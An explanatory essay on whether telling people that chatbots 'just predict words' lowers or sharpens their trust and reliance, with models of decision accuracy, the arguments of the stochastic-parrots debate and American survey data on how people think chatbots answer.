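# How telling people that chatbots "just predict words" affects their trust in them

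## What the messages say and how trust is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then train further to answer people. Scientists, journalists, teachers and companies have spent several years explaining these systems to the public. Many of their explanations play the technology down by saying that a chatbot just predicts words or does not understand what it produces. Such statements are deflationary messages, and the people who make them mostly want the public to trust chatbots less, or at least less blindly. Whether the messages have that effect is a separate question from whether they are true.

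Researchers, campaigners and universities all make such statements. *Stop Treating AI Models Like People* was a response, in the spring of 2023, to a US senator who had said that chatbots could teach themselves. In it, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, wrote that language models simply work out how likely different strings of words are, "without any deep or human-like comprehension" of their output. The American campaign group Public Citizen wrote the same year, in *Chatbots Are Not People*, that the models "do not 'understand' the statements they stitch together". George Mason University tells its students in *Understanding AI* that AI systems "do not 'know,' 'understand,' or 'feel'" and are, internally, very complicated statistical models.

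### Three claims in one message

The George Mason wording makes several claims in one short message. One, about how the system works, is that it is a statistical model that predicts words. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, makes this claim in its simplest form. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes LLMs as models of how word forms are distributed in text, which people use to "repeatedly output likely next words".

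The words "know" and "understand" refer to intelligence. LibreTexts' *Why AI doesn't think or understand the way humans do*, a college text, says, "AI is not thinking. It's predicting." The teaching centre at Toronto Metropolitan University tells lecturers that LLMs process language without understanding it.

"Feel" refers to experience, meaning whether the system has any sensation or consciousness at all. Luccioni and Marcus also claim that the models don't feel, telling readers in a subtitle that the models neither love them back nor are sentient.

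A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, though speakers tend to treat each as if it followed from the last. For example, the American broadcaster PBS tells viewers in *How Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Work* that the models guess the next word, then adds that to guess well "the AI also has to understand the sentence". PBS therefore accepts the claim about mechanism and denies the claim about intelligence. People also routinely separate intelligence from experience. Most would say that a dog feels pain even though it cannot do their taxes, and that tax software does this work without feeling anything.

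Anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to something that is not human, includes attributions of both intelligence and experience. An attribution of intelligence is the belief that a system can reason, know and plan. An attribution of experience is the belief that it can feel or be conscious. A message could lower one of these beliefs without changing the other. Attributing intelligence to a chatbot might affect whether someone follows its medical advice, while attributing experience to it might affect whether they grow attached to it.

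The word "understand" is also ambiguous. At a public debate covered in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender argued that LLMs do not really understand, because human understanding involves much more than words, including context. A listener could easily mistake this for a claim that the chatbot is unreliable, but a system could lack understanding in Bender's sense and still be right nearly every time.

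Real messages often include the reliability claim too, along with instructions. George Mason University warns students that chatbots invent facts and academic sources, and tells them to always review the output. *What I want my kids to know about GenAI* (Silva, 2026), a University of Pittsburgh guide for parents, explains prediction and then advises families to double-check important information and consult other sources. If people become more careful after reading such a guide, the cause could be the description of the machine, the warning about errors, or the advice to check. A study would have to vary these parts separately to show which one made the difference.

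### How a chatbot produces an answer

The phrase "it predicts the next word" summarizes a process with two stages of training and a loop that runs each time someone asks a question.

The first stage is pre-training, which CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* describes as now the standard starting point for AI systems that work with language. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, split it into tokens, which are usually a little shorter than a word, and convert the tokens into numbers. According to Carleton College's *How Generative AI Generates Text*, the model predicts the next word in a passage. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.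 After a vast number of repetitions, the parameters hold a great deal of information about grammar, style and facts, because all of these help predict the next word.

A model fresh from this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may produce a list of further questions, since web pages contain such lists. So developers train it again. TechRadar's *How does ChatGPT actually know what to say* describes this second stage as using more specific data and feedback from human reviewers to make responses more useful and appropriate. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, for instance in mathematics and programming. The slogan leaves this stage out, but careful critics include it. In her 2024 University of Washington slides, Bender describes chatbot output as plausible continuations that are also "likely to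 get high scores from human raters". After the second stage, "likely next word" means the word to which the retrained model gives a high probability, not the word most likely to appear on the internet. The retraining has shifted those probabilities towards answers that people or automatic checks scored well.

When a user types a question, the following happens (the core of it is in UCF's *How do generative AI tools like ChatGPT work*, from the University of Central Florida):

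1. The software cuts the question, together with the earlier conversation, into tokens.
2. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next.
3. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness.
4. It adds that token to the text and goes back to step 2, until the answer is complete.

This loop has no database of stored answers. Many current chatbots can also search the web or run a calculation. The software then pastes the results into the text, and the loop continues. Many also generate lengthy working before the answer the user sees.

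Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 85% and "Sydney" 10% (invented figures). The software will usually pick Canberra and occasionally Sydney. Developers can turn this randomness up or down with a setting called temperature. Randomness is only part of why chatbots make things up, though Silva tells parents it is the reason. With the randomness switched off, the software would always take the most probable token, which could still be wrong if the training text on the subject was scarce or mistaken.

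A chatbot runs the same word-prediction loop whether its answer comes out right or wrong. Silva tells parents that when the system is right, it is right because it predicted correctly. But "it predicts words" would describe a model that is right half the time as well as one that is right 99 times in 100, so a listener can't learn from it alone how often to believe the answers, or which ones to believe.

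### Trust, reliance and telling answers apart

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though in everyday speech "trusting a chatbot" can mean either. Trust is the attitude that a system can be depended on when the outcome is uncertain, and studies usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is how a person acts on the system's answer, by adopting or rejecting it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and concluded that stated trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

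People's trust in a system and their use of it don't always match. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may think poorly of a system and have to use it anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a chatbot to save time, reduce their workload or just see what it can do, none of which requires much trust. Conversely, a person with a high opinion of a chatbot may check everything because the stakes are high. A survey in which trust falls after a deflationary message is therefore evidence about attitudes, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted differently.

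Records of real conversations have the opposite gap, because they show users' behavior but not their private trust. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted users' replies to chatbot answers by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it. They stress that their labels capture only visible acts. A user who silently looks the answer up elsewhere and then carries on the conversation will appear in the log as having accepted it.

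Reliance can go wrong in two ways:

- Over-reliance is accepting an answer that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as an act and not a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts chatbot-written code with a security hole in it.
- Under-reliance is rejecting an answer that is right. People may do this because they overrate their own ability, or because an earlier error put them off.

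A person's overall acceptance rate is a poor guide to over-reliance or under-reliance. The important measure is discrimination, which is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 30 points. If a message lowers those figures to 70% and 40%, the person over-relies less but under-relies more, and is no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it changes them to 90% and 40%, discrimination rises to 50 points. Both changes would look like healthy scepticism in a study that counted only wrong answers. Calibrated reliance is the closely related ideal in which a person's willingness to accept an answer rises and falls with the chance that it is right.

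Many experiments use a finer measure, in which the participant answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then gives a final answer. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 worked this way. This method separates reliance from agreement, since a participant who already had the chatbot's answer in mind did not need the chatbot. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) identifies the informative cases as those in which a participant who starts out wrong should switch to the AI's right answer, or one who starts out right should reject the AI's wrong answer. Researchers then report the share of good outcomes in each case. This method counts over-reliance more narrowly than the definition above, since it includes only people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one. It also differs from ordinary use, where few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot.

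All of these measures require questions with known correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people now ask LLMs about life choices and ethical questions, which have no clear benchmark, and that even factual answers can be partly right. Experiments therefore concentrate on quizzes, estimates and diagnoses, and their results are less informative about advice on personal decisions, such as whether to leave a job.

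Complacency means lowered vigilance, which can come from either trust or dismissal. In the reliance literature it means unchecked trust, and Raees and Papangelis list it as a source of over-reliance alongside automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In arguments about deflationary messages it can also mean dismissal, where a person who has heard that a chatbot is mere autocomplete decides that the technology is too limited to matter and stops paying attention to it. In an experiment, unchecked trust shows up as a high acceptance rate for wrong answers. Dismissal may show up as a low acceptance rate for right ones, or not at all if it mainly affects whether people take the technology seriously as a public matter. Disillusionment is a loss of trust in the chatbot, or in the experts who described it, after experience has contradicted what someone said.

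### What a fall in acceptance does to accuracy

The most common outcome in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed was the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 of the 22 reported. Accuracy is what most users care about, but it depends on several things. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in two thirds of cases and a person follows it in two thirds of cases. At that acceptance rate, final accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong recommendations and corrects each one, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

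A small formula shows how the pieces fit. Let

- p be the share of the chatbot's answers that are right,
- aR be the share of right answers that the user accepts,
- aW be the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, and
- h be the user's accuracy when deciding alone.

Then

**Final accuracy = p[aR + (1 − aR)h] + (1 − p)(1 − aW)h**

The first term covers the questions the chatbot gets right. The user ends up right by accepting the answer, or by rejecting it and then finding the right answer unaided. The second term covers the questions the chatbot gets wrong, where the user has to reject the answer and then solve the problem. That second step is easy to forget when a message is meant only to make people doubt the chatbot.

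The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. A user working alone is right 60% of the time (h = 0.6), the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and the user accepts 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The first term is 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.882, the second is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.003, and final accuracy is 88.5%. The table shows how final accuracy changes when a message alters the acceptance rates, and when the chatbot is much worse.

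| Chatbot's accuracy (p) | Right answers accepted (aR) | Wrong answers accepted (aW) | Discrimination | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 88.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 84.0% |
| 90% | 95% | 50% | 45 points | 91.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 0 points | 50.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 52.0% |

With the good chatbot, a message that makes people equally suspicious of every answer lowers their accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while one that only cuts acceptance of wrong answers, from 95% to 50%, raises it by 2.7. In that second case, shown in the third row, the user and chatbot together do better than the chatbot alone (90%) and far better than the user alone (60%). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes these two baselines for studies of this kind, along with a benchmark for the best possible combination of person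 and AI.

The gain is modest despite the large improvement in discrimination, because a chatbot that is right 90% of the time makes few errors for the user to catch. For this user, final accuracy falls by 0.36 points for each one-point drop in acceptance of right answers, but rises by only 0.06 points for each one-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers. A message would have to reduce acceptance of wrong answers by six times as many points as it reduced acceptance of right ones to keep final accuracy unchanged.

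With the chatbot that is right half the time, the same blanket suspicion raises accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0%. The user has become no better at spotting errors, but doubt helps here because this chatbot is less accurate than the user. When someone accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate a, the formula simplifies to h + a(p − h), so accepting fewer answers raises accuracy if the person is more accurate than the chatbot and lowers it if the chatbot is more accurate. At p = 0.5 and h = 0.6, the best policy is to ignore the chatbot and score 60%.

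Researchers have a good reason to show participants many wrong answers. If only one answer in ten were wrong, each participant would see very few errors, and the estimate of aW would be unreliable. But when half the answers are wrong, the design favours general scepticism, at least for participants who would get more than half right on their own. A deflationary message can therefore improve decisions in the experiment but worsen them when the same people use a chatbot that is usually right. The calculation is slightly different for true-or-false tasks, because rejecting a wrong answer automatically leaves the right one. If half the answers are wrong and the participant cannot tell which, final accuracy is 50% at any acceptance rate, so distrusting every answer does not reduce accuracy. The formula also assumes that the user is equally good at the questions the chatbot gets right and those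 it gets wrong. If the chatbot's errors fall on hard questions, the user will often get them wrong too, and catching an error will improve accuracy less than the table suggests.

Final accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the joint accuracy of a person and an AI can rise because the person gets better at telling right advice from wrong, or simply because the person accepts more advice from a system that is mostly right. Reporting aR and aW separately solves both problems. Readers can then see whether a message improved people's judgement or only lowered their acceptance, and can work out what effect the same change would have at the accuracy of real chatbots.

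## Arguments for and against the message

The idea that people will be less impressed by a chatbot once they know how it works dates back to the first chatbots. In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966) presented an early conversational program and wanted readers to think less of it. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock phrase. For "It seems that you hate me", it could match the words "you" and "me", drop the opening and print "What makes you think I hate you". Some users were still very hard to convince that no human was answering.

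Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program's workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". He said the observer then thinks "I could have written that" and stops considering the program intelligent. Peters (2026) recounts in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that Weizenbaum, ten years later, called users' readiness to credit ELIZA with understanding "powerful delusional thinking".

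But an explanation of ELIZA's rules is much more informative than "it predicts words". A reader who has the rules can work out what ELIZA will reply to a new sentence, and can see that it would follow them even if the reply made no sense. Knowing that a modern chatbot predicts words doesn't let anyone work out its answers or think "I could have written that". Weizenbaum's remark is therefore better support for explanations that let people foresee what a machine will do than for a slogan.

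### The case for playing chatbots down

LLMs have no short list of rules to reveal, so the best-known modern argument starts from their training data. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Language pairs forms, such as strings of letters, with meanings.
2. The training data contain only the forms. A model can learn which forms go together, but not what they mean.
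3. People who read a text automatically build a picture of its writer, including what the writer believes and intends. They do this with machine-made text too.
4. The impression that the machine means something therefore comes from the reader.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" called a language model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means that it works by probabilities. The paper warned that fluent text with no accountable author could encourage automation bias. It gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". People who can't see or read the original may take a fluent mistranslation for what the author meant. The paper also cited tests in which language models had scored well by exploiting accidental clues in the questions. Those tests used models from before 2021, so they are weak evidence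 about current ones.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London recommended that people repeatedly remind themselves how these systems work. For example, a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring's destruction with "the Shire". A reader knows that the first is a fact about the real Moon and the second a fact about a novel, but the model produces a likely continuation in both cases.

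Shanahan doesn't mind people saying that a phone "thinks" they are in the car park, because nobody takes this seriously enough to reason with the phone. But chatbots are so convincing that people do take such words seriously, so Shanahan advises caution with "knows" and "believes". Shanahan's stated aim is to avoid crediting systems with abilities they lack while making the best use of the abilities they have. This amounts to calibrated reliance, which would sometimes require people to trust a chatbot more.

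*Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) gives a psychological reason to expect the message to work. It draws on a theory that people first assume unfamiliar things are like themselves, then correct that assumption as they learn more, which would explain why children anthropomorphize more than adults. Chatbots make the correction harder by using "I", expressing sympathy or offering opinions, and users' trust grows with such behaviour whether or not the system deserves it. Even "I'm not sure, but..." may make a chatbot seem more human while warning the user of a possible error. The paper suggests that how people describe a system can matter more than the system's own wording, and asks researchers and developers to avoid humanlike descriptions. It is a position paper based on other people's findings, and it did not test whether plainer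 descriptions change users' trust.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, propose saying what a system is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", since "good at" suggests that it has skills. They also worry that a sentence such as "the model lied" hides the responsibility of the company that built the model. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the campaign group EPIC, similarly argue that describing AI in human terms lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. A message could succeed by this standard if it made people hold companies responsible, even if it didn't change how anyone used a chatbot's answers.

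### What the training objective leaves open

Critics of the message mostly accept that chatbots predict words, but object to the word "just". Pre-training adjusts a model to make better predictions, by whatever internal means work. Suppose a text contains "347 × 28 =". No model can have seen every possible multiplication, so one that had developed a procedure for multiplying would predict the next characters better than one that relied on memory. Researchers can find out whether a model has such a procedure by testing it or examining its internals, but not from its training objective alone. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same word-by-word loop as the deflationary messages, and adds that current LLMs are "surely more than" stochastic parrots.

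Shanahan considered this argument in 2022 and replied that, whatever mechanisms a bare model contains, it cannot compare its words with the outside world and so cannot judge whether they are true. This reply applies only to the bare model, which Shanahan distinguishes from the larger system around it. A chatbot that searches the web or runs a calculation can compare its words with something. Developers also reward correct answers in the second stage of training, so the model no longer learns only from which words follow which. Philosophers can dispute whether such a reward gives a model any access to meaning, but it does push the model towards the right answers that users want.

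In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denied claiming that chatbots are nothing more than next-word predictors, as some readers had thought. The paper describes a series of systems that starts with a bare model and moves on to a simple chatbot, a system that can also take in images, one that can fetch web pages or run programs, and finally one that controls a robot or a character in a virtual world. The word "belief" becomes more appropriate at each step, because people originally used it for creatures that look at the world and change what they do as a result. For example, a simple chatbot can't go and see whether a pot is full of water, but one that accepts photographs can at least examine a picture of the pot.

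The claim that a chatbot "does not understand" has a different weakness, because its truth depends on the standard used for understanding. Weizenbaum (1967) argued in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that the purpose of a conversation determines how much understanding is enough, and that neither humans nor machines ever understand absolutely. In the stochastic-parrots argument, understanding requires an intention to communicate. A schoolteacher might require only that pupils draw valid conclusions from what they have heard. A chatbot could fail the first standard but meet the second, which is the one that matters to someone who wants help with the leaflet in a box of pills.

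### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances, or strategies for predicting what something will do. A chess computer illustrates them:

- From the physical stance, an observer predicts its next move by tracing electric currents through the chips. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice.
- From the design stance, the observer ignores the currents and asks how the program scores positions, assuming that it works as its makers intended.
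- From the intentional stance, the observer treats the computer "as if it were a rational agent", in the words of Dennett's that Shanahan quotes. It wants to win and can see the threat to its queen, so it will move the queen.

Predictions from the physical, design and intentional stances can all be correct about the same behaviour. "It predicts words" describes how a chatbot works (the design stance), and "it knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia" credits it with knowledge (the intentional stance). The first description rules out the second only if a mechanical explanation leaves no room for a mental one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments that it does. To prove that talk of mental states is superfluous, a deflationist would have to show that mental and mechanical explanations cannot both hold, and that the mechanical one is informative enough on its own. The paper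 concludes that current arguments do neither. It claims only that crediting LLMs with some mental states is "at least defensible", and allows that better arguments against doing so may yet appear.

"There is no good evidence that a chatbot feels anything" is a safer message than "it predicts words, so it cannot feel". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) advises against taking a chatbot's talk of feelings as evidence of feelings, but leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious.

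Dennett's distinction also shows what deflationists get right. A user who takes the intentional stance expects a chatbot to behave like a well-read person, and often it does. But a well-read person who has never heard of some minor nineteenth-century chemist will usually say so, while a chatbot may well invent a plausible biography. A user who takes the design stance is better placed to anticipate this error, knowing that developers trained the model to produce plausible text and that very little of the training text mentioned this chemist. However, the phrase "it predicts words" leaves out the useful part of this warning, which is that little of the training text covered the subject. Researchers have since made explanatory videos based on these stances and tested them on viewers.

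### Two results from 2026

Some deflationists go further and infer that a word predictor can't solve hard problems, or can do so only by luck. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

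Two results from the autumn of 2026 test this inference. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method, and OpenAI denies using his work.

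The other result comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best model scored 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. Fable could use tools, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

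Luck can't explain the proof. If a proof had 200 steps and each had an independent 90% chance of being right (invented figures), the whole proof would be correct about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Language models do predict words, since they produce their output one token at a time, but it is false to conclude that they can't solve hard problems.

In defense of the message, Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task "does not make a system 'intelligent'". But if intelligence is separate from performance, a system's lack of it gives users no reason to doubt its answers. Bender also argues that a test score supports no wider claim about ability unless someone has a theory of how the system produces right answers. Testers may be mistaking likely next words for reasoning. This is a fair objection to drawing large conclusions from an exam, but a weaker one to the proof, which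 is correct however the system arrived at it.

The most useful reply is that very capable systems still make fluent errors. Fable 5.2 got about a quarter of the exam wrong, and people who can't solve such questions themselves can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one. The Navier–Stokes result came from thousands of agents, and a computer checked the final proof, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule gets one answer that usually nobody checks.

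A narrower message withstands these objections. A chatbot composes its answers from likely next words, and its wrong answers can be as well written as its correct ones, so good writing is no evidence that an answer is right. This message sets no limit on what chatbots can do, so a chatbot's next mathematical proof won't refute it. It removes one bad reason for believing an answer, but it doesn't help people identify which answers are wrong.

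### From the message to better decisions

Supporters and critics also disagree about how the message affects listeners' thinking. For a deflationary message to improve decisions by changing what people think a chatbot is, four things must happen in sequence, and researchers can test each one.

| Link | Supporters expect | Critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| The message changes a belief | People attribute less intelligence or experience to the chatbot | The belief hardly moves, or comes back with the next fluent conversation |
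| The belief changes trust | Trust falls, because people had trusted the chatbot as they would a knowledgeable person | Trust stays where it was, because it depends on how useful past answers were |
| Trust changes reliance | People accept fewer answers unchecked | People carry on as before, because the chatbot saves them time |
| Reliance becomes more discriminating | Acceptance falls mainly for wrong answers | Acceptance falls as much for right answers as for wrong ones |

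Even people who favour the message disagree about whether it can change beliefs. Abercrombie and colleagues think that knowledge can correct anthropomorphism. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, suspects that the tendency may be too deep for that. In a classic experiment, Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes, and all but one viewer described the shapes as if they were chasing, fighting or wanting something. Language is an even stronger signal, since infants already treat communication as a sign that someone is there. *LLMorphism* (2026) likewise suggests that people assume, as a rule of thumb, that fluent, responsive language has a mind behind it. Luccioni and Marcus call the urge to personify chatbots "irresistible" for many people, but still propose public education as a remedy. These views can be compatible, because a person can know that a film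 shows only moving shapes and still see a chase.

Questionnaire answers may also not reflect what people believe. Peters lists ten attitudes that people might express by saying "ChatGPT is conscious", among them playful imagination, loyalty to an online community, a wish to give the expected answer, and sincere belief. If fewer people agree with the sentence after hearing a deflationary message, some may have learned only which answer the researcher wants. A better test would be whether the new belief shows up in their other judgements and survives an argument against it.

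How the message affects trust depends on which belief it changes. If it makes people less likely to believe that a chatbot has feelings or other experiences, it could leave their trust in the chatbot's facts unchanged, just as people trust calculators that have no feelings. It could even raise that trust if people think of unfeeling machines as impartial. Convincing people that the chatbot is less intelligent should affect factual trust more, unless they have already found it to be right most of the time.

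A message's effect also shrinks as it passes from belief to trust to reliance. As an invented example, suppose a message lowers belief in a chatbot's intelligence by 0.5 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing effects on different scales. If each standard deviation of belief moves trust by 0.5, and each standard deviation of trust moves reliance by 0.3, then reliance falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, a two-group experiment needs about 63 people per group to detect the change in belief and about 2,800 to detect the change in reliance. A message can also affect reliance directly, for instance by telling people to check the chatbot's answers. But if it works only through belief and trust, a small study could find a clear change in belief and no change in behaviour, even if belief did affect trust and trust did affect reliance.

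Better discrimination is the hardest step, because people can only reject wrong answers selectively if those answers look different to them. Supporters have a plausible mechanism, since many users may already have a rough sense of which answers seem doubtful but ignore it. The table models this sense by giving each answer a score for how plausible it seems to the user. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the user accepts any answer above a threshold. The accuracies are the same as before, 90% for the chatbot and 60% for the user alone.

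| User | Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | −1 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 points | 90.1% |
| Wary | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38.3 points | 83.0% |
| Dismissive | 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 13.6 points | 65.6% |

A message that turns a credulous user into a wary one nearly triples discrimination, although the user has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. Pushing the user further, towards dismissing the chatbot's answers, undoes the gain. General doubt can therefore improve discrimination in people who accept almost everything and reduce it in people who are already careful. Accuracy still falls at each step, as in the earlier example, because this user's guesses are worse than the chatbot's answers.

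If the wary user looks up the doubtful answers instead of guessing, and finds the right answer 95% of the time, final accuracy rises to 95.2%. To achieve this, the user has to check about 35% of the chatbot's answers. On these figures, doubt helps only when people have a good way to act on it. If a message adds "check it against another source", most of its benefit may come from those words.

### Complacency and disillusionment

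Critics also predict that trust in chatbots will drop after the message and recover with use, perhaps to above its starting level, while trust in the speaker falls. Someone persuaded that chatbots are mere autocomplete may later read about the Navier–Stokes proof, or watch a chatbot repair a program that nobody in the office could fix. They would then abandon the belief, and might also lose trust in the scientist or teacher who passed it on, including in that speaker's sound warnings about errors. The damage should be worst for "it can't solve hard problems" and slight for "its mistakes are as well written as its correct answers", which experience will tend to confirm.

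Supporters of the message expect disillusionment to come from overselling instead. Bender and Inie argue that humanlike language leads people to expect too much of AI systems, which are then likely to disappoint them. Bender points out that AI researchers have promised too much before and lost their funders' confidence. The United States cut its funding sharply after a critical report in 1966, and Britain did so after another in 1973. If overselling is the main danger, telling people that chatbots just predict words protects them by lowering their expectations before they encounter errors.

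Each side could be right about different people, since some may see the chatbot succeed unexpectedly and others may see it fail unexpectedly. To compare the two predictions, researchers would need to give people different messages, follow them for weeks as they use the chatbot normally, and ask separately how much they trust the chatbot and how much they trust whoever described it to them.

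## What surveys show people believe about chatbots

Both predictions assume that people have heard the message and, at least for a while, believed it. American surveys suggest that most people haven't absorbed its central claim, that chatbots predict words. Fewer than three in ten adults pick word prediction when asked what a chatbot does, although about half know that chatbots make things up.

### How people think a chatbot answers

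The most direct evidence comes from an August 2025 poll of 2,301 adults by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research. They weighted the answers to match the national population and gave a margin of error of 3.2 points. Searchlight then published the full dataset, which *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses. The pollsters asked, among other things, what AI is actually doing when it responds to a prompt.

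| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relaying an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The four shares add up to 100%, so people who didn't know had to pick an answer. Someone guessing at random among four options would be right 25% of the time, so some of the 28% who chose word prediction may have been guessing. Suppose that everyone in the 6% who chose the hidden human was guessing, and that guessers spread evenly over the four options. Then 24% of adults were guessing, 22% recognized word prediction, 39% believed in the database and 15% believed in the script. These figures are rough, but the database belief is still the most common by a wide margin.

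Many people choose "not sure" when a poll offers it. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for, and 34% chose "large language model" while 48% said they weren't sure. This suggests that many of Searchlight's respondents may have had no settled idea of how chatbots work before they saw the list, although knowing the abbreviation is different from knowing how they work.

The wording of the correct option could also have put people off. "Guessing" suggests that the answers are unreliable, so someone who has had many good answers from ChatGPT might reject that option. The question therefore measures whether people agree with a fairly blunt description that plays down what chatbots do, as well as whether they know how chatbots work.

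Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people how they work. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole population. Frequent users did better on a separate question about how AI systems learn to write, as did college graduates and members of Gen Z, the youngest adults. Overall, 39% of adults gave the best answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. YouGov found a similar age gap for the abbreviation, which 60% of Gen Z and 18% of Baby Boomers knew.

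Knowing about the training data may even support the belief that chatbots look up answers in a database. In the survey, 39% of adults knew that chatbots learn from huge amounts of text, but only 28% chose word prediction, so at least 11% knew the first fact without choosing the second. A person could reasonably think that the system stores the text it was trained on and looks things up in it. Explaining only that a chatbot "was trained on the internet" does not correct this belief.

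More people know that chatbots make things up than know that they predict words. When asked what it means for an AI system to "hallucinate", 51% knew that it makes things up. Another 21% thought that it creates images in its mind, and 18% thought that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Non-users did slightly better on this question than users (52% to 49%), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. By the same subtraction, at least 23% of adults knew about invented answers but didn't choose word prediction.

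### Why the database belief matters

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers can still expect mistakes, since a database entry may be out of date or the system may fetch the wrong one. But a database returns nothing when it has no entry, so this person will take any answer as a sign that a record exists. A chatbot will usually produce an answer whether or not its training text covered the subject.

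Suppose two people ask a chatbot for the dose of an uncommon medicine and an article to support it. One believes the chatbot looks up answers in a database. That person might check that the dose is current and that the chatbot has not confused two drugs with similar names, but would have little reason to suspect that the dose appeared in no source or that the article does not exist. The other person knows that the chatbot composes each answer and picks words with some randomness. That person can ask again, treat a different dose as a warning, and search for the article before relying on it.

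Saying "it predicts words" corrects a specific mistake for people who believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. That is a better argument for the message than the general hope that it will make people less impressed. But listeners still have to work out that a word predictor can invent a source. It is more direct to say, "It writes a new answer each time, and can make up names, figures and references."

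Some corrections replace the database picture with another misleading one. SMACNA, the trade association for American sheet-metal contractors, cited the 45% figure and tried to correct the misconception among its members. Its *January AI Reality Check* (2026) warns that people who believe in a lookup will think the AI just finds the right answer in a list and that a few keywords are enough for a prompt. It then explains that a chatbot learns from its training and creates a new response from scratch, "again like people do". A reader could come away understanding more accurately how chatbots produce text but also more inclined to anthropomorphize them.

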